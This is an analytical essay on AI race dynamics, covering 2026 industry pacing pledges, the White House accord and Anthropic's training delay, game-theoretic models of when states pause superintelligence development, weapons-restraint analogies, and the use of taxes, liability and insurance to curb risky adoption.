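Evaluators can change what rivals believe about each other, although they do not make racing less profitable. If they confirm that Anthropic is keeping a promise to slow down, OpenAI has less reason to fear that Anthropic is racing in secret. That fear undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This works only if evaluators can share their findings on a company's speed, as well as its safety, with rivals or the public.

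Three rival leaders endorsed the essay within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of them gave a speed or a date.

Agreement like this is weak evidence of restraint, because even a company that intends to race benefits if its rivals slow down. The executives may also have been reacting to the same political threat rather than to each other. Elections were 51 days away, legislators were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that a public commitment to safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

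Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. This meant giving up more than an endorsement would, but it also spared OpenAI some pressure from shareholders, and the company could still raise money privately. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

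ABC News reported that President Trump opposed a coordinated slowdown and that his White House did not want the United States to lose its edge over China. Parekh recalled in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) that Washington had called the idea a hoax. The opposition mattered most for Amodei's second step, because competitors that agree to limit their output risk breaking antitrust law, and an agreement to slow down remained legally dangerous without government support. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, but a company can do that work without agreeing with its competitors on how fast to move.

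On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". It sets out four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and supervision by independent board members, and refers vaguely to future laws. Basu describes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". The White House task force overseeing the companies' progress was also meant to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

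The companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines in December, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

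These dates let outsiders see which companies keep their promises, so the dates may affect beliefs. They hardly affect payoffs, because the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the commitments limits how fast a company trains or releases models, so a company could meet every deadline without slowing down.

### Did anyone slow down?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 58 days after Amodei's essay. The research group Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* that the model had scored a record 174 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record of 169. By November 17, OpenAI had a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* found that it was roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

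Epoch AI had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, or 5 points in a little over four months. The new record was above the earlier trend, so progress at the frontier showed no sign of slowing in the two months after the pledges.

The companies had probably begun work on both models before September, so the scores are a poor test of whether they slowed their training, but a better one of whether they held back finished models. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September but released the next version within about two months.

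The clearest documented delay came at the end of November. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, from theft. No security incident had forced the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

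Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, and it was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, according to Parekh. Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

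People disagree about how much time they gain. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated their effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The last row of the table shows the longer waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require.

| Step | Applies to | Estimated delay to very advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Anthropic | 2 to 3 days |
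| 14-day wait after each new model | Anthropic | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | All frontier companies | 2 to 5 months |

The estimates for the waiting periods cover the time from the arrival of AI that matches the best human AI researchers to the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. They are highly uncertain and assume that companies keep to the waits throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland thinks his model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay.

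A six-week pause in pretraining at Anthropic delays dangerous AI by only days, because the company's other research continues. Amodei called the same six weeks very substantial, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may therefore lose a large part of its lead while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives, which is why few companies can be expected to do much pausing alone.

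Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control of its AI. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then gain 84 days if all work stopped during the waits. The actual gain would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Häggström considers even 84 days hopelessly inadequate.

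Much of Anthropic's restraint depends on its rivals. It will wait 14 days whatever they do, but it wants a wait of 60 to 90 days only under a law that also applies to them. Häggström objects that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so. That argument is strongest for a company well ahead of the rest. If a rival is equally advanced and keeps racing, one company's longer wait does little to reduce the shared danger unless it persuades the rival to wait too.

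Amodei thinks good practices spread through a process he calls a race to the top. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This mechanism changes payoffs because a safety practice that attracts staff reduces the disadvantage of holding back. But Amodei also says that it works best for a leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, centers his criticism on this effect in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), arguing that Anthropic induces others to race by racing so that it can lead on safety.

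No rival appears to have matched Anthropic's pretraining delay or its 14-day wait by early December. Anthropic had announced both only days earlier, so this is not yet much evidence about how others will respond.

### Restricting discoveries about encryption

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back together on the narrower matter of research into cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Their models had found weaknesses in it, and the US National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team in contact with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

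In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They had also told the government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

Several things made restraint easier here than in the race to build better models. A company that keeps an attack secret loses some scientific credit but few customers. Publishing the attack could expose the company's own systems, so the company would bear part of the harm. Only two companies had to act, and a joint statement meant that neither had to go first. The agency's request gave them another reason to hold back, since defying it could damage their relations with the government.

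Two companies that agree to hold back can withhold only their own discoveries. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If a third developer finds and publishes a weakness that the two companies withheld, their restraint may only have given people time to fix their systems, though that time is valuable if people use it.

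### Whom a slowdown protects

Critics suspect that leading companies want a slowdown because it would protect them from competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's proposals were sure to bring new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. In September David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their favor.

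One reply to the critics is that Amodei wants lighter rules for small companies. Lawfare notes that he repeatedly calls for fewer hurdles for young companies not working at the frontier, and his November proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These limits would protect an ordinary start-up, but the critics are also concerned about a well-funded challenger that is about to catch up.

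A speed limit that made every frontier company advance at the same rate would preserve the leader's lead over such a challenger. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, however, applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it slows the leader but not a company that is still catching up. Anthropic has also begun to slow down before any law requires it, which partly answers Sacks's dare. But its voluntary steps are much smaller than the ones it wants the law to impose, so they don't show what it would do if it had to slow down that much alone.

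Investors are another obstacle. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, noted in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell in the days after the executives called for a slowdown. Martin added that spending on AI could reach 2.5% of American output in 2027, so a slowdown at these companies would probably affect the whole economy.

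However, share prices have not always fallen when a company held back. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after it announced the training delay and the 14-day wait. They had dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before. Investors may have thought the steps were too small to hurt profits, or they may have been reacting to something else. A few hours of trading cannot show how they would respond to a year-long delay.

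Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. That description fits an assurance game better, because in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma a company would race even if it were sure the other would slow down. If the executives mean what they say, they mainly need to verify each other's restraint. But if investors would reward a company for racing ahead while its rivals slowed down, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma and also need penalties.

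Developers outside the group can also undo its restraint. Some release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which the developer cannot recall. Others are in China, beyond the reach of an American agreement. Amodei accepts that US companies' lead over China limits how far they can slow down, and he puts that lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If the pretraining delay set Anthropic back a full six weeks, it would use up 12% to 23% of such a lead.

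Slowing down within that limit could still be worthwhile if a few extra months were enough to make the next models safe. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious about an agreement. If China were still determined to race, he would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Much of this disagreement is about whether China would hold back if it saw the United States do so.

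## When states hold back and when they follow rivals

If the United States held back, whether China did the same would depend partly on how it read American intentions. This is the security dilemma described earlier, in which one state's effort to protect itself can lead its rivals to arm. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage over defenders and when weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defense.

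Much of AI can be used for both defense and attack. A system that finds flaws in a government's own software can find the same flaws in a rival's. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, note that when states cannot tell the two purposes apart, they are all pushed to escalate to avoid being exploited. Export restrictions can also look like a threat. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China to protect its own security, but China may see this as an attempt to keep it permanently weak, which gives it a reason to make its own chips.

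A state that cannot keep up might attack instead. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is likely to provoke such an attack unless rivals don't realize what is at stake, don't know how far the project has got, or think they can still win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that a nuclear power probably would not go to war over a rival's research while superintelligence still sounds like science fiction, but might if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

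### A model of two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would pause the development of superintelligence out of self-interest. One state, the leader, may be ahead of the other, the follower. Four quantities describe their situation:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the lead. It is 0 if the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does.
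- The cost of lost control, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −*C*.
- The uncertainty, σ, is how much room there is for the state that is behind to win anyway.

Each state chooses once between racing and pausing. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate of extinction risk in these surveys was often around 5%, but at least 38% of the researchers gave disasters on this scale a chance of 10% or more.

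When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)).

Racing alone multiplies a state's odds of winning by *e*^*B*, where *B* is 0.15/σ. If σ is 0.1 and the states are level, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

A state pauses when *C* is high enough to outweigh this gain. Let *L* be its chance of losing when both make the same choice, which is 1 − *P* for the leader and *P* for the follower. The paper's appendix gives these minimum values of *C*:

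if the rival pauses: (*W*/0.15)(1 − *e*^(−*B*))*L* − 1

if the rival races: (0.85*W*/0.15)(*e*^*B* − 1)*L* − 1.

The table applies them to a contest in which the loser gets nothing (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1.

| Minimum *C* at which | Level states | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if follower pauses | 1.59 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Follower pauses if leader pauses | 1.59 | 2.79 | 3.56 |
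| Leader pauses if follower races | 8.86 | 4.31 | 1.35 |
| Follower pauses if leader races | 8.86 | 13.42 | 16.38 |

Compared with winning safely, a state loses 1 if it is defeated and 1 + *C* if there is a catastrophe. On this scale, evenly matched states will join a mutual pause if they consider catastrophe at least 2.6 times as bad as defeat. A state would pause while the other races only if it considered catastrophe almost ten times as bad as defeat.

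### The four situations

The leader has less to fear from pausing, so the outcome depends on whether the follower would join a pause and whether the leader would pause even if the follower raced.

| Capability gap | Both race | Trust decides | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *C* below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | *C* below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never | Above 4.31 |
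| 0.2 | *C* below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

When trust decides, the states are in an assurance game, and each pauses only if it expects the other to.

The leader pauses alone when it is far enough ahead to put safety first and the follower still has a better chance of winning by racing. With a gap of 0.2 between them, the follower has a 12% chance of winning if both pause and a 38% chance if it races alone. The leader's caution therefore encourages the follower to race, as in the game of chicken.

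Roussel and colleagues say that the pressure to race is greatest when states are level, but with these numbers the pressure in their formulas peaks at a small lead of about 0.13, where both states race whenever *C* is below 3.1. At that point the follower is far enough behind to race whatever the leader does, and the lead is too small for the leader to hold back safely while the follower races.

A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, level states both race only when *C* is below 0.81. Greater uncertainty has a similar effect, because extra speed is less likely to decide who wins. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.2, level states both race when *C* is below 0.76 and both pause when it is above 2.16.

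Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the two states always builds it. So a "pause" in this model means reaching superintelligence more slowly and without any danger. A real moratorium might end with the safety problem still unsolved, which would make pausing less attractive. The states also choose only once, so unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, neither can slow down and watch what the other does.

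### Three views of the race between the United States and China

People who think racing is the dominant strategy believe that *W* is high and *C* is modest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to give its owner complete military dominance. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarizes and disputes the popular version of the argument, which is that if we don't build it, someone else will, and that would be worse.

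Abraham and colleagues give a condition for this view to be right. Two equally capable states choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to succeed gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both suffer an expected loss of *c* if either accelerates. If *x* is the chance that a state still comes first when only its rival accelerates, accelerating is dominant when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

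Suppose coming first is worth 100 more than coming second and *x* is 0.2. Accelerating is then the better choice whatever the rival does, as long as *c* is below 30. If accelerating brings a 15% chance of catastrophe, this remains true unless the loss from the catastrophe would exceed 200.

Above that level, the states face a coordination game, but mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large *c* becomes, because one accelerating state is enough to cause the full danger, as with the shared harm described in the first section. Roussel and colleagues find a region where both states pause without trusting each other, but this result depends on their assumption that a careful state can win and end the race. They acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence. If it did so carelessly, the careful state's victory would not have prevented the disaster, and a state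 that paused alone would achieve much less.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down later to get safety right. Roussel and colleagues' model partly supports this. In the model, a leader with a gap of 0.2 pauses against a racing follower when *C* is above 1.35, while a state level with its rival pauses only when *C* is above 8.86. But the model assumes the lead already exists, and a state that has to race to get one faces the risks of racing before it can slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that China might attack before the lead became decisive, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be safe.

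Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, which puts *W* near 1, but think this also makes *C* high. A system able to defeat a nuclear power would be the worst one to lose control of. It would also have to improve extremely fast to keep rivals from catching up, leaving little time to learn how to control it. They also warn that the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government, a danger that *C* leaves out. In Roussel and colleagues' example, Katzke and Futerman's description of the race as a problem of trust is correct for two level states if *C* is between 1.59 and 8.86.

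A government that thinks defeat is as bad as extinction has a *C* of zero when *W* is 1, and it races. Katzke and Futerman's example of a United States that builds superintelligence assumes this. Their argument therefore works only if governments fear catastrophe much more than defeat. When the physicist Arthur Compton considered the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

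In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question *W* instead. They suggest that AI may improve in many small steps, none of them decisive. A state might need to be fifteen steps ahead to dominate its rival, and it would struggle to build that lead if the rival could steal its models or sabotage its data centers. It also would not dominate anyone if it lost control of its own AI.

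They express this by lowering the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. In their table, mutual racing is worth 1 and holding back alone is worth 0. Racing is no longer strictly dominant, but a state with any doubt about its rival still does better by racing, because it loses nothing if the rival holds back and gains 1 if the rival races. Restraint becomes attractive only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, or if the rival's choice depends on one's own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the rival's choice does depend on one's own, since a state that races is likely to convince its rival to race too.

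In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives another reason to expect a low *W*. He argues that to escape nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's weapons in a single operation that it could never test. The enemy could use decoys, move its weapons at random or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. If Fearon is right, even a state far behind in AI can deter an invasion.

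| View | Winner's advantage, *W* | Cost of lost control, *C* |
|---|---|---|
| Racing is dominant | 1 | Below 1.59 |
| Trust decides | 1 | 1.59 to 8.86 |
| Winning is not decisive | Below 0.39 | Any |

When states are level and σ is 0.1, they would join a mutual pause even if *C* were zero, as long as *W* is below 0.39, but they would pause against a racing rival at any *C* only if *W* were below about 0.10.

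Governments' beliefs about *W* matter more than its true value. Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same volume as Fearon, warns that a state might attack because it fears a disarming first strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Persuading governments that winning would not be decisive could therefore make both racing and war less likely.

### What polls say about governments

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, so a pause may be closer to states' self-interest than people assume. They cite a survey in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe, and others in which 61% thought AI threatened humanity and 43% were at least somewhat concerned that it would cause human extinction. They also point to the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023,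 and to the government safety institutes that followed.

The surveys are poor evidence of what governments believe. They cover only Americans, and a pause needs China too. Their questions differ, so the results cannot show a trend. The results also don't measure *C*, which depends on how people compare catastrophe with defeat. A person can fear extinction and still want the United States to build superintelligence before China does.

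The declaration and the institutes are better evidence because governments acted, and China signed the declaration. But US policy has since moved the other way. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration named its AI plan that July "Winning the Race". American voters had not become less worried, so public concern alone evidently does not determine what a government does.

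### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

One state's adoption of a dangerous weapon does not always force every other state to follow. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Many states that could have had nuclear weapons either didn't build them or gave them up. Sweden, Brazil, Argentina, South Korea and Taiwan all ended work that could have led to a bomb. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. When North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, neither South Korea nor Japan followed.

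States that did adopt nuclear weapons often followed a direct rival. The Soviet Union built its bomb after the United States did, and Pakistan tested its weapons within weeks of India's tests in 1998. This resembles a cascade through a network, in which each state responds mainly to its enemies rather than to the share of states worldwide that have adopted. South Korea and Japan had nuclear-armed enemies too, but the United States had promised to defend them, which made holding back less dangerous. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, and pressure from the superpowers also made adopting less attractive.

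This record is less encouraging for the states leading a race. The five great powers of the early Cold War all built nuclear weapons. Restraint was common among states that had a protector or no nuclear-armed rival, and neither condition has a counterpart for the United States or China in AI.

Biological weapons are a rare case in which a superpower gave up a weapon first. President Nixon ended the American offensive program in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections that could have exposed the expansion. The United States did not resume its program even after it learned of the Soviet one. Its nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack, so it lost little by holding back alone.

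States first followed each other in adopting chemical weapons and later gave them up. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and Britain was using gas by September. In the Second World War both countries had large stocks, but neither used them against the other in battle, largely because they feared retaliation. A treaty banning possession took effect in 1997, and its members had destroyed all their declared stocks by 2023. Syria's use of sarin during its civil war did not lead the major powers to rearm. Great powers can therefore abandon a weapon that nearly all of them have adopted, though in this case it took most of a century, and generals had never found the weapon very useful.

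### How AI differs from these weapons

Nuclear programs need special materials and large plants, and other countries can detect a bomb test from far away. AI data centers are also large, but Miles Brundage writes in the same volume as Fearon that outside signs are unlikely to show whether their computers are doing civilian or military work. In this respect AI is more like biological weapons, which the Soviet Union developed in secret for years.

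AI also has far greater commercial value than nerve gas. A country that gave up nerve gas lost almost nothing its economy needed, but one that gave up advanced AI might lose new medicines, software and industries. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, so holding back would do less economic harm and be easier to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the 2025 volume, argue that civilian and military AI are deeply integrated and often identical. The strongest public models today fit Vaynman and Volpe's view, since they are general products that companies sell for everything from coding to research. A secret military project might one day fit Katzke and Futerman's description better.

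AI is also much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A state that steals a bomb design still has to produce the uranium or plutonium, which can take years. A state that steals a trained model can run it as soon as it has enough chips. *Against racing to AGI* reports that experts generally placed AI companies at the second or third of five security levels in 2025, and only the highest would stop a determined attack by a leading state.

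Easy copying encourages restraint by lowering *W*, because a lead is worth less when others can steal it. But it also weakens restraint by letting more actors adopt cheaply, including some that no treaty or protector restrains. Nuclear restraint lasted partly because few states could build weapons quickly if they changed their minds.

### What the United States and China are doing

Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended an AI program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Yet the US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing.

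The same paper finds little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. It attributes much of the talk of a race to American technology companies, which can use such talk to argue against regulation. *Against racing to AGI* noted in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, that researchers still moved between countries and that many leading models were open to download. But a government that meant to race would have reason to hide it, and a Chinese company can race even if its government doesn't. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

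The United States and China first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that they had held another round by late September 2026, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. According to China's account of the summit that followed, reported by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, President Xi told Trump that the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

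ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' official texts. The texts establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another meeting planned for November. Neither quoted passage mentions a limit on what either country may build.

The incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which is one danger of the security dilemma. The channel is weak evidence that either government would accept a pause, because a hotline is useful even to states that intend to race. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963 and kept enlarging their arsenals for years. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected competition to continue.

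Three weeks after the summit, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

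These rules would limit who can copy Chinese AI but not how fast China develops it. They may be a precaution against misuse, an answer to American chip controls or an attempt to protect a commercial lead, and Washington cannot easily tell which. They also weaken one argument that there is no race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published the same month, points to the absence of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. The draft rules are a step toward that kind of secrecy, though still far from it.

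### What middle powers can do

Most countries have no say in whether anyone builds superintelligence, but they would suffer if the builder lost control of it. Starting their own frontier projects could make that loss of control more likely. Roussel and colleagues expect pausing to be rational in fewer circumstances as more competitors join. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a survey that counted 72 projects aimed at human-level general AI in 37 countries by 2020.

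Japan did without a nuclear bomb because it could rely on American protection. Middle powers may likewise do without their own frontier AI if they can rely on access to someone else's. Access that a supplier can withdraw at will is much less reassuring. The United States and China could therefore discourage new projects by guaranteeing other countries the use of their models, whereas suddenly restricting access would encourage such projects.

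A few middle powers can also influence the leaders. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments could make supplies depend on safety standards, although one country acting alone might lose business and anger a protector. Other middle powers can test models and publish the results, which gives Washington and Beijing evidence about *C* that does not come from a rival.

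Countries can also prepare for a race they can't stop. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make itself resilient to whatever happens and able to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Smaller countries could apply the same idea by securing their power grids, hospitals and software. If a state can withstand a rival's more advanced AI, it loses less by being behind and has less reason to follow. The security dilemma returns only if its defenses can also be used for attack, so patched software and stockpiled vaccines are safer choices than better hacking tools.

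## Taxes, liability, bans and targeted incentives

A government usually has more power over its own firms than over a rival state. It can tax a risky capability, make adopters pay for accidents or ban adoption. In the many-actor example, the gain from adopting is 2, and the penalty for lagging behind is 10*x*, where *x* is the share of actors that have adopted. An actor adopts when 2 + 10*x* exceeds its private risk cost *h*, which is spread evenly from 4 to 8 across actors. A policy can change the gain, the penalty or the risk cost, or it can remove the choice through a ban.

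### Taxes before and after tipping

A charge of τ on each adopter cuts the gain from 2 to 2 − τ. The fraction of actors that adopt next period becomes *F*(*x*) = (10*x* − 2 − τ)/4, so the critical share is

*x* = (2 + τ)/6.

A charge of 1 therefore raises the critical share from one third to one half, as does liability that adds 1 to every adopter's risk cost. Compensating non-adopters for a fifth of their losses also raises it to one half, because it cuts the penalty for lagging from 10*x* to 8*x*.

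Universal adoption is much harder to reverse, because even the most cautious actor continues until the charge τ exceeds 4. Delay raises the required charge even before adoption is universal. To reverse adoption, a charge must lift the critical share above the current share *x*, so it must exceed 6*x* − 2. The table applies this formula to the group that started at 36%.

| Period | Share adopting | Charge needed to turn it back |
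|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 100% | 4 |

Because of hysteresis, the government can drop the charge once the share of adopters is below one third. Until then, most of the industry is paying it, whereas nobody pays a charge introduced before anyone has adopted.

Compensating actors that hold back can narrow the range of gains over which the outcome depends on past adoption, whereas a charge only shifts the range, leaving it 6 wide. Covering a fifth of the loss from holding back narrows it to 4, and covering three fifths removes it, so adoption no longer has a tipping point. However, compensation is expensive when many rivals adopt.

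### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it does to others, which turns shared risk into private risk. Suppose an adopter has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does 100 of damage to outsiders. If courts make it pay for that damage, its risk cost rises by 1, as it would under a charge of 1. The government doesn't have to estimate the danger in advance, because the firm has a reason to do so.

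But a firm cannot pay more than it owns. If the damage were 10,000, full liability would add 100 to the risk cost and nobody would adopt. For a firm with assets of 150, however, liability adds only 1.5, so the critical share rises to 58% and universal adoption remains possible. For a start-up with assets of 20, liability adds only 0.2. It therefore does least to deter the firms with the fewest assets, which may be the ones that start the spread of adoption.

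Under negligence rules, a firm pays damages only if it took less than reasonable care, and courts often consider what is normal in the industry. Adopting risky AI could therefore look more reasonable as more firms do it. Strict liability avoids this problem because a firm pays whether or not it was careless.

A government can also require firms to insure against damage beyond their assets. Cover of 1,000 against a 1% risk would cost about 10 a period, far more than the 4 that ends universal adoption. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurance also makes firms safer. Insurance can make them less safe, because an insured firm has less reason to be careful. Insurers can counter this by making the firm bear part of each loss, charging riskier firms more, inspecting them or refusing to cover them.

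Trout finds insurance most promising for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because customers already punish firms for defective products. But insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged clients to hide information. Trout recommends compulsory catastrophe insurance for major AI developers, ideally from a mutual insurer that they own together. Each developer would then help pay for its rivals' accidents, so it would have a reason to object when they are careless. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but it did not fund the research.

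An earlier paper by Trout, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), takes nuclear power as a model. It proposes making only the developer strictly liable for AI catastrophes, up to a limit. A firm's assets already limit what it can pay, so setting the legal limit well above them and requiring insurance makes more money available to victims.

No insurer could pay the damages from a disaster that killed much of humanity, and there might be no court left to award them. To deter that kind of harm, a government has to charge firms in advance or forbid the activity.

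Even perfect liability would leave developers competing for the prize of arriving first. Gan calculates how much this matters for three racing laboratories.

| What changes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| Each laboratory counts all the danger it adds | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 12% |
| Both, as under a common rule | 6% |

The balance between the two causes depends on how dangerous the race is. With a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the prize explains 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which Gan can remove the causes. Lowering that chance to 25% reduces the prize's share to 44%.

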